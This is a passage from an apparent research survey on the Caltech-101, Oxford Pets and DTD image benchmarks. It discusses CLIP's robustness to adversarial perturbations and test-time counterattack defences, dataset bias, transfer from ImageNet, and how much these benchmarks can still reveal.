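Clean accuracy also sets an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a picture that the model gets wrong without an attack counts as wrong under attack too. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy adjusts for this. Under AutoAttack, TeCoA keeps 76% of its clean accuracy on Caltech-101, 60% on Pets and 69% on DTD. Its robust accuracy of 17.3% on DTD is therefore low mainly because it recognizes unaltered textures poorly, and by this measure it is less robust on Pets than on DTD. UCAT keeps similar shares on Pets and DTD, 59% and 57%.

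The data used for adversarial training may matter most on Pets. In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, a TeCoA model trained on Tiny ImageNet at 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 3.96% on Pets at that budget. Schlarmann and colleagues' ViT-L/14 TeCoA model, trained on ImageNet at the same budget, had 55.2%. The difference between the two models was 51 points on Pets, 39 on Caltech-101 and 11 on DTD.

ImageNet covers most of the dog breeds in Pets, while Tiny ImageNet covers only a few. The ImageNet model was therefore trained to tell many of these breeds apart under attack. It was also larger, and its training images were more detailed, which may have helped especially with breeds. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it shows that models described as "TeCoA at 4/255" can have almost no resistance on Pets or a substantial amount.

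### Adapting with labelled images

A researcher with labelled images from the new dataset can train a network on attacked versions of them. Robust linear initialisation, a 2023 method, starts with a network that already resists attacks. It first trains only a linear classifier on attacked images, then fine-tunes the whole network. Fine-tuning with a randomly initialised classifier would make large, unhelpful updates to the rest of the network, which could destroy some of its resistance.

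Many pretrained models have no such resistance to preserve. Gradually raising ε, as Ngnawé and colleagues did in 2025, gives these models time to learn the new classes before they have to recognise them under attack.

Accuracy under attack can peak early in fine-tuning, as it did on Caltech-256 in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. A researcher who saves the model with the best clean accuracy could therefore miss the one most resistant to attack.

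Much of this evidence comes from datasets related to the three discussed here. The published tests of robust linear initialisation and of the gradual schedule include Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs, which resemble Caltech-101 and Pets, but neither has texture classes like DTD's. The benefit could be quite different on DTD, which has a small training set and overlapping class labels.

### Defending CLIP at test time

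Some researchers leave CLIP's weights alone and alter each test picture before CLIP classifies it. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* introduced a method of this kind called test-time counterattacks (TTC). It relies on an observation about attacked pictures, which is that a little random noise n moves their image vectors less than it moves those of clean pictures. TTC measures this movement as

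s = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

If s is at least 0.2, TTC treats the picture as clean and adds only the noise. If s is smaller, TTC counterattacks by searching for a change of up to 4/255 per pixel value that moves the image vector as far as possible from its current position. For example, if noise moves a vector of length 10 by 2.5, s is 0.25 and TTC doesn't counterattack. If noise moves it by 1.2, s is 0.12 and TTC does. The search doesn't need the correct label. It relies on the assumption that the attack has put the vector in the wrong position and that moving it away will usually help.

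TTC raised CLIP's robust accuracy against ten-step PGD attacks at 1/255 from 14.67% to 65.78% on Caltech-101, from 1.04% to 57.87% on Pets and from 2.98% to 27.32% on DTD. Clean accuracy fell by about 4 points on Pets and DTD and rose slightly on Caltech-101.

*Diversifying Counterattacks* argues that TTC searches too narrowly and proposes DOC, which at each step adds a random component at right angles to the main search direction and carries over part of the previous step. The table gives the paper's results against ten-step PGD at 4/255, with clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

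| | Caltech-101 | Pets | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 85.69% / 0.60% | 87.35% / 0.00% | 40.43% / 0.11% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 64.41% / 21.41% | 53.94% / 3.96% | 20.11% / 5.19% |
| TTC | 85.99% / 35.90% | 60.70% / 25.89% | 36.12% / 11.91% |
| DOC | 86.54% / 52.05% | 74.05% / 46.52% | 36.44% / 19.68% |

On these figures, DOC, which needs no training, beats the TeCoA model on both measures for all three datasets. It lowers clean accuracy most on Pets, by 13 points. A counterattack on a clean picture moves its vector away from the correct position, and where breeds lie close together, even a small move can lead to the wrong breed.

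DOC also replaces TTC's all-or-nothing threshold with a weight that sets the strength of the counterattack. The paper's description of this weight contradicts its formula. The description treats pictures whose vectors move little under noise as probably clean, but the formula gives them the strongest counterattack. The description is probably wrong, since the formula agrees with the observations in the TTC paper.

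Both methods work best when the defender knows how strong the attack is. TTC used two search steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against attacks at 4/255. Its clean accuracy on Pets fell from 83.35% with two steps to 64.70% with five. The TTC paper recommends no more than three steps when the attack's strength is unknown, so a real user would have less protection against strong attacks than in the best reported results.

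### Attackers who know about the defence

In the TTC experiments, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not that the user would alter the attacked picture before classifying it. The attacker therefore looked for a change δ to the picture x that makes CLIP misclassify x + δ, whereas the defended system applies a correction h and classifies h(x + δ). An attacker who knew about h could look for a change that still works after the correction. This attacker could also use any change the first attacker found, so if both search equally well, the defended system's accuracy against the informed attacker can be lower but not higher.

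The TTC results suggest that this difference could be large. The same experiments tested a much simpler defence, which averages CLIP's answers over nine flipped and cropped versions of each picture. It scored 67.56% on Caltech-101 at 1/255, slightly more than TTC, and 50.33% on Pets. Random noise alone was much less effective, at 18.90% on Caltech-101. If flipping and cropping can undo so much of an attack, the attack probably depends on CLIP receiving the exact picture its creator expected.

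A stronger standard attack doesn't solve the problem if it is still aimed at undefended CLIP. In DOC's experiments at 4/255, the version without DOC's two additions, which amounts to TTC, averaged 21.43% against ten-step PGD and 21.97% against AutoAttack. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, so its score should have been lower. Its changes were probably better at misleading CLIP alone but no better at surviving the counterattack. DOC itself fell from 31.04% to 25.89%, so it is more sensitive to the choice of attack, but these results don't show how it would do against an informed attacker.

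The TTC paper acknowledges the objection, citing a study of earlier test-time defences by Croce and colleagues (2022) as evidence that attackers can get around such defences by designing attacks for them. It also outlines how an attacker could include TTC in the search and says this may break the defence, but it reports no accuracy under such an attack. DOC's main comparisons use only PGD, CW (another standard attack) and AutoAttack.

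TeCoA, FARE and UCAT don't have this weakness, because their resistance is in the weights, which the attacker already knows. In the TTC paper, adding the defence to such models raised robust accuracy on Pets at 1/255 from 38.35% to 42.25% for TeCoA and from 31.07% to 51.46% for FARE. The attacker again knew the weights but not the counterattack, so only the lower figure in each pair comes from an attack on the complete system.

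## Do scores on these datasets predict robustness elsewhere?

An adversarial attack changes a picture by a few brightness steps without moving the object. In everyday use, a model must also handle larger, unplanned changes, such as a chair seen from behind, a different camera or blur. Caltech-101, Pets and DTD contain few of these larger changes, so a high score on them can predict robustness elsewhere only indirectly, if models that do well on ordinary pictures also tend to do well on unusual ones.

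### Averaged pictures that people can still recognise

Caltech-101 pictures of the same class have very similar layouts, as Ponce, Berg and colleagues showed in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (2006). One of them, Antonio Torralba, resized the pictures in 100 of the classes to 150 × 128 pixels and averaged each class pixel by pixel. People can still recognise many of the classes from these averages, because most objects are near the centre, in a typical pose, with little around them. If the objects had varied widely in position and pose, each average would have been an almost uniform colour. The same averaging on ten classes from the 2006 PASCAL challenge, a contest in recognising objects in realistic scenes, produced blurs in which the objects were barely visible.

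The uniformity of Caltech-101's images is partly deliberate, since Fei-Fei and colleagues flipped and rotated some of them to suit their program. Pets and DTD have similar limits, because annotators removed photos of off-centre and badly lit animals from Pets, and DTD's textures fill almost the whole frame.

Ponce and colleagues saw two problems with the fixed layout of Caltech-101's pictures. A program can exploit the layout and then fail when it changes, and a program that can handle changes in size or angle gains no advantage. They were also unsure what the rising scores meant. When programs had to choose among all of the dataset's classes, the best accuracy rose from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006. Three methods based on quite different principles reached about that top score, and a baseline that compared shrunken grey pictures got 16%, almost as much as the 2004 program. Researchers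 had worked with the same pictures for years, so some of the rise could have come from tuning their programs to them.

### A model of early vision that passed one test and failed another

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, tested whether Caltech-101 requires a program to handle changes in position, size and angle. They built a model that has no means of doing so. It imitates V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, where many cells respond to edges at a particular angle.

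The model converts a picture to greyscale, evens out its local contrast and passes it through 96 filters, one for each combination of 16 orientations and six stripe widths. It then clips the outputs to between 0 and 1 and evens out the contrast again. A standard linear classifier learns the classes from the result. Neuroscientists would regard this as a "null" model that should do badly on any serious test of object recognition.

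On Caltech-101 it got 61% right with 15 training images per class and 67% with 30, as good as or better than most published systems of the time. A linear classifier on the raw pixels got only 16% and 17%.

Pinto and colleagues then gave the model a seemingly much easier task, telling cars from planes. They rendered the pictures from 3-D computer models so they could control how much each object's position, size and pose varied. The model did well when there was little variation, but its accuracy fell to chance level (50%) as the variation grew. Raising the number of training images per class from 100 to 1,530 helped only slightly (by 2.7% at one level of variation), so a shortage of training images was not the cause.

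The experiment shows that a program could reach the best Caltech-101 scores of 2008 without tolerating ordinary changes in viewpoint. The V1 model scored far below today's level of about 95%, so the experiment leaves open whether a program could reach that level without this tolerance. Modern networks may well cope with such changes, but we can't tell from their Caltech-101 scores, because the test requires hardly any tolerance of them.

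*A High-Throughput Screening Approach*, which reused the V1 model, suggests using its score as a lower bound on how much of a test set a program can solve through trivial regularities. By that measure, the V1 model's 50% on the cars and planes is a better starting point for judging a new model than its 67% on Caltech-101.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

A more direct check is to test a program on pictures from a new source. The 2005 PASCAL challenge had two test sets for motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people. The first was a random sample from the same standard collections as the training images, which included Caltech's. The second came from Google's image search and local photographs. The twelve teams did worse on the second set.

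Backgrounds explain part of the drop. J. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Ponce and colleagues summarise, trained a classifier only on the parts of each picture outside the object. It could often name the object in the test set from familiar sources, but it was less reliable on the new pictures, and close to guessing for bicycles. The objects still mattered most, since adding the background to them did not improve accuracy. But a classifier trained on plain backgrounds did worse on cluttered ones, while one trained on shuffled backgrounds generalised well.

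In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros compared a set of popular datasets, partly by training on one and testing on another. They found that adding training pictures from other datasets often lowered accuracy on the original test set. More data normally helps, so the extra pictures must have differed enough from the test pictures to mislead the classifier. They complained that some collections meant to represent the visual world "have become closed worlds unto themselves". *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), published after deep networks had arrived, still treated generalisation across large datasets as an open problem.

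The programs in those older tests learned from a single small collection, whereas CLIP learned from 400 million web images and its zero-shot classifier is not fitted to any of the three datasets. We therefore can't use the older results to predict how badly CLIP would do on a new collection. They do show that we need a new collection to find out, because a random split of the old one keeps its backgrounds and framing the same in training and testing.

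### Do better ImageNet models transfer better?

A dataset's limited pictures would matter less if performance on it always predicted performance on others. Kornblith and colleagues found a strong correlation between the ImageNet accuracy of 16 networks and their accuracy on 12 other datasets, including Caltech-101, Pets and DTD.

All 12 datasets came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, asked whether the pattern holds for pictures that people took for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six such datasets. For each dataset they fitted a straight line,

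score on the dataset = a + b × ImageNet accuracy

where the slope b is the number of points gained for each extra point on ImageNet. These are the results for models above 70% on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Task | Correlation | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | animals in automatic wildlife photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| APTOS | severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas | proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
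| SIIM-ISIC | malignant skin lesions | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | leaf diseases | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A model ten points better on ImageNet would score about three points higher on the protein images and one point higher on the wildlife photographs. It would gain half a point or less on the other four datasets.

A flat line can also mean that a task is too easy. This is probably the case for EuroSAT, where most of the models score above 99% and better ones have almost nothing to gain. The eye disease data left more room to improve. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades, the winner of a public contest scored 0.936, while Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from a ResNet-50 after adding training data, larger images and more varied alterations of the training images. A ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, got 0.890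 with the same additions.

The narrow range of models probably doesn't explain the weak correlation either. Leaving out weak models does lower a correlation, but Kornblith and colleagues found a strong one with networks that covered a range just as narrow, from 71.6% to 80.8%. Fang and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 part of that work with their own training set-up and again found a strong correlation. The likely cause is therefore the datasets themselves. The practical datasets differ more from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets do, by a standard measure of the difference between image collections.

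### What the practical datasets imply for the three small ones

Fang and colleagues tested whether ImageNet accuracy, rather than scores on Caltech-101, Pets or DTD, predicts scores on the practical tasks. Using their results to judge these three datasets as predictors therefore takes some arithmetic.

Let r₁ be the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and a small dataset's scores, and r₂ the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and a practical dataset's scores. The correlation between the small dataset and the practical one must then lie in the range

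r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Suppose r₁ is 0.95 for Pets, an invented but plausible figure for a strong trend, and r₂ is 0.12, the figure for cassava leaves. The correlation between Pets and cassava scores could then be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.42. Even at 0.42, Pets scores would account for only about 18% (0.42²) of the variation between models on cassava leaves, and at −0.20, models with better Pets scores would tend to do slightly worse on cassava.

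Caltech-101, Pets and DTD are probably poor guides for choosing between good models for a medical or agricultural task. Other practical datasets seem to be better guides. Fang and colleagues found that, for every dataset except EuroSAT, a model's average score on the other five helped predict its score on that dataset beyond what its ImageNet accuracy could predict.

Pretraining may still be useful for such tasks, and web data may help. CLIP's ViT-L/14 beat all 19 models on four of the six datasets. The result also doesn't concern distribution shift, where the classes stay the same and the model usually gets no further training. Fang and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues (2021), who found that higher accuracy on ordinary test images often brings higher accuracy on shifted ones.

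### Accuracy and robustness in 326 models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, supports Miller and colleagues' finding. It compares 326 image models on nine qualities, including accuracy on ImageNet and robustness to attacks, to corruptions such as blur and JPEG compression, and to new domains such as sketches and silhouettes. Each robustness score is divided by the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures, so that a model doesn't count as robust just because it is accurate.

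More accurate models tended to rank higher on robustness to new domains and to attacks. They also relied less on backgrounds, which the study tested by pasting objects onto backgrounds from other classes. Accuracy is therefore a rough guide for choosing from a large and mixed collection of models.

It is much less informative about a particular pair of models:

| | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept on corrupted pictures | Share kept in new domains |
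|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 51% | 50% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76% | 76% | 104% |
| 19 models, standard training | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| The same designs, A1 recipe | 80% | 6% | 31% |

The share of accuracy that a model keeps in new domains can exceed 100%, partly because some of the new-domain collections have fewer classes than ImageNet. ResNet-50 and CLIP's ViT-L/14 have equal accuracy, but CLIP keeps twice as much of it in new domains. A1, a long training schedule that combines several popular improvements, raised average accuracy by a point but almost wiped out accuracy on corrupted pictures. Comparing the two recipes on unaltered pictures alone would therefore have favored the one that handles corrupted pictures worse.

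The attack results need more caution. Hesse and colleagues combine a one-step attack with a ten-step one, and models trained with the A1 recipe kept 47% of their accuracy despite never having trained against attacks. Such figures can reflect weak attacks as well as resistant models, although the researchers report very similar conclusions with AutoAttack. Greater resistance to attacks went with worse performance on corruptions and new domains among convolutional networks, but with better performance among transformers.

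Hesse and colleagues worked only with ImageNet and do not claim that their findings hold for other datasets. Models with the same accuracy on Pets could differ in other respects either more or less than models with the same accuracy on ImageNet.

How a model was built may predict its robustness better than its score on these datasets does. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on pictures with corruptions, changes of style, pasted objects and coloured geometric masks. Of the pictures each model had originally classified correctly, they measured the share it got wrong after the change. This share fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The larger models had usually trained on more images, so neither figure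 isolates one cause. Careful selection of the training images also mattered. The most robust model, a version of DINOv2, had an error share of 10.3%, and SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it.

The same study shows how narrow robustness can be. ResNet-50s trained on pictures with masks were robust to masks of other shapes, but not to masks in new colours.

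### Test-time adaptation on the small datasets and on shifted ImageNet

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question directly, because it covers Caltech-101, Pets and DTD as well as shifted pictures. It re-examines test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts its answers using the unlabelled pictures it is classifying. Earlier researchers had often copied rival methods' scores from other papers, but Sheng and colleagues ran 15 methods themselves with the same models and prompts. They used ten small datasets, plus ImageNet and four variants of it: newly collected photographs, artistic renditions, photographs that models often misclassify, and sketches.

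Some methods work on one picture at a time. TPT adjusts the prompt until CLIP gives confident and consistent answers to altered copies of the picture. ZERO takes a vote among the copies on which CLIP is most confident. Others learn from the pictures that came before. ECALP links test pictures and class names in a network of similarities and spreads labels along the links, and BoostAdapter compares each picture with stored earlier ones and with altered copies of itself. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP:

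| | Caltech-101 | Pets | DTD | Four ImageNet variants, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 85.9% | 83.6% | 40.4% | 40.7% |
| TPT | 87.9% | 84.7% | 42.4% | 43.8% |
| ZERO | 86.4% | 84.0% | 39.1% | 44.2% |
| BoostAdapter | 87.4% | 84.2% | 41.0% | 44.9% |
| ECALP | 88.5% | 85.5% | 44.3% | 42.5% |

ECALP has the largest average gain on the three small datasets, 2.8 points, but one of the smaller gains on the ImageNet variants. ZERO gains 3.5 points on the variants but slightly lowers the average on the small datasets. Sheng and colleagues ran 13 of the methods on both kinds of test. Across those 13, the correlation between the average gain on Caltech-101, Pets and DTD and the average gain on the four variants is −0.08, so results on the small datasets were practically no use for predicting which method would help most on shifted pictures.

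Thirteen methods is a small sample, and many of the gains are small enough for chance to affect their order. But the result with SigLIP, a different model, was similar. Five of the seven methods that Sheng and colleagues tried on it lowered average accuracy on the ten small datasets while raising it on the ImageNet variants. ZERO lowered average accuracy by 2.5 points on the small datasets and raised it by 5.1 points on the variants.

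This is consistent with the positive trend among 326 models. SigLIP scored far above the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on both kinds of test, with 73.9% against 55.8% on the small datasets and 67.3% against 40.7% on the variants. When models differ that much in design and training, the better one often does better on both. But if two methods adjust the same model, a gain of a point or two on the small datasets may come from something that helps only there. ECALP, for instance, benefits when similar pictures keep arriving, as they do in a test set with dozens of pictures per class.

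Accuracy scores also don't show changes in how far users can trust a model's confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right. On the small datasets, it averaged 5.7% for CLIP alone and 32.2% for ECALP, the most accurate method there. When Sheng and colleagues mixed attacked pictures into the stream of Pets images, the OnZeta method's accuracy on the clean pictures fell from 83.8% to 78.7%, presumably because the attacked pictures had corrupted what it learned from the stream.

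### How much room is left

In 2006, when the best programs scored about 60% on Caltech-101, Ponce and colleagues already wondered whether the dataset was near the end of its useful life. Kravets and colleagues' SEPRES has since reached 96.5% with 16 labelled images per class. In 2020, Salman and colleagues' fine-tuned networks reached 94.4% on Pets and 77.1% on DTD with full training sets, though larger models have probably passed those scores.

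| | High published score | Mistakes left on a common test set | Share of those mistakes in one point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.5% | 86 of 2,465 | 29% |
| Pets | 94.4% | 204 of 3,669 | 18% |
| DTD | 77.1% | 431 of 1,880 | 4% |

On Caltech-101, a model at this level must correct more than a quarter of its remaining mistakes to gain another point, and some of those may be labeling errors. Suppose a new model misclassifies 20 pictures that the old one got right. It must then correct about 35 others for the improvement to be distinguishable from chance, a net gain of 15 pictures or 0.6 points. Fewer than six gains of that size would eliminate all the remaining mistakes. Caltech-101 can still separate good models from poor ones, but it can hardly rank the leading models, and Pets has nearly the same limitation.

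Only one texture word counts as correct for each DTD image, so the highest achievable score is somewhere below 100% and there is less room for improvement than there appears to be. There should still be more room above 77% on DTD than is left on the other two datasets.

The few-shot versions of the tests leave more room for improvement, especially DTD with one image per class, where accuracies near 50% are normal. Higher scores there show that a method learns better from few examples, but they are weak evidence of robustness.

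### Changes that the unaltered test sets leave out

Researchers can add some of the missing changes to the existing pictures. Others need new photographs.

The lack of corrupted images is the easiest gap in the three datasets to fill. Blur, noise, poor contrast and heavy compression are simple to apply to any test picture, and the labels mostly remain correct, except perhaps for DTD's finest textures.

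Researchers can't change the viewpoint in an existing photograph, for example to show the other side of an anchor. Pinto and colleagues argue for using rendered objects, which let researchers increase the difficulty step by step and see which change causes a model to fail. They concede that their rendered cars and planes lacked other kinds of real-world variation, such as changes in lighting, objects that hide one another and bodies that bend.

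Even the wildlife results from Fang and colleagues do not test models on a new camera or place. The dataset includes a separate test set from places that do not occur in training, but Fang and colleagues used only places that do. A motion sensor takes the pictures, so animals appear at odd angles, and some pictures do not show the labelled animal because every picture in a sequence has the same label. Pets is even further from such a test, because its animals are centred and their owners chose to photograph them.

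Sketches, paintings and silhouettes test robustness to a new domain, because they keep the class but change almost everything else about the image. The ImageNet variants include such images for everyday objects and many dog breeds. This test makes less sense for DTD, since a drawing of a "porous" surface may no longer look porous.

### Reasons to keep using the three datasets

The commonly used test sets for these three datasets total about 8,000 images, so a researcher can run dozens of methods with several seeds and a few models without a large computing budget. With larger test sets, researchers often have to drop the repeated runs that show whether a gain is real.

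The datasets are also old enough to allow comparisons between studies many years apart. Pinto and colleagues thought Caltech-101 was misleading, but credited it with getting researchers to compare their programs on a common test. They also warned against the opposite mistake of making a test so hard that no model makes progress and nobody learns which approach is better. Comparisons over time depend on studies using the same classes, splits and measures, and this consistency is a particular weakness of Caltech-101.

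The three datasets cover objects, closely related breeds and surface patterns respectively, and methods that help on one often do nothing for another. ECALP gains 3.8 points on DTD, twice its gain on Pets. Fang and colleagues call Kornblith's 12 datasets object-centred and narrow in their sources. All three datasets here have narrow sources, but "object-centred" describes DTD poorly.

The datasets are probably most useful for catching failures. When Sheng and colleagues applied a method called DPE to a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial attacks, accuracy on Pets fell from 76.0% to 2.8%, about what guessing among 37 breeds would give, and accuracy on Caltech-101 fell from 78.3% to 24.1%. Accuracy on DTD fell only from 26.2% to 25.7%, so a researcher who had tested on that dataset alone would have missed the failure.
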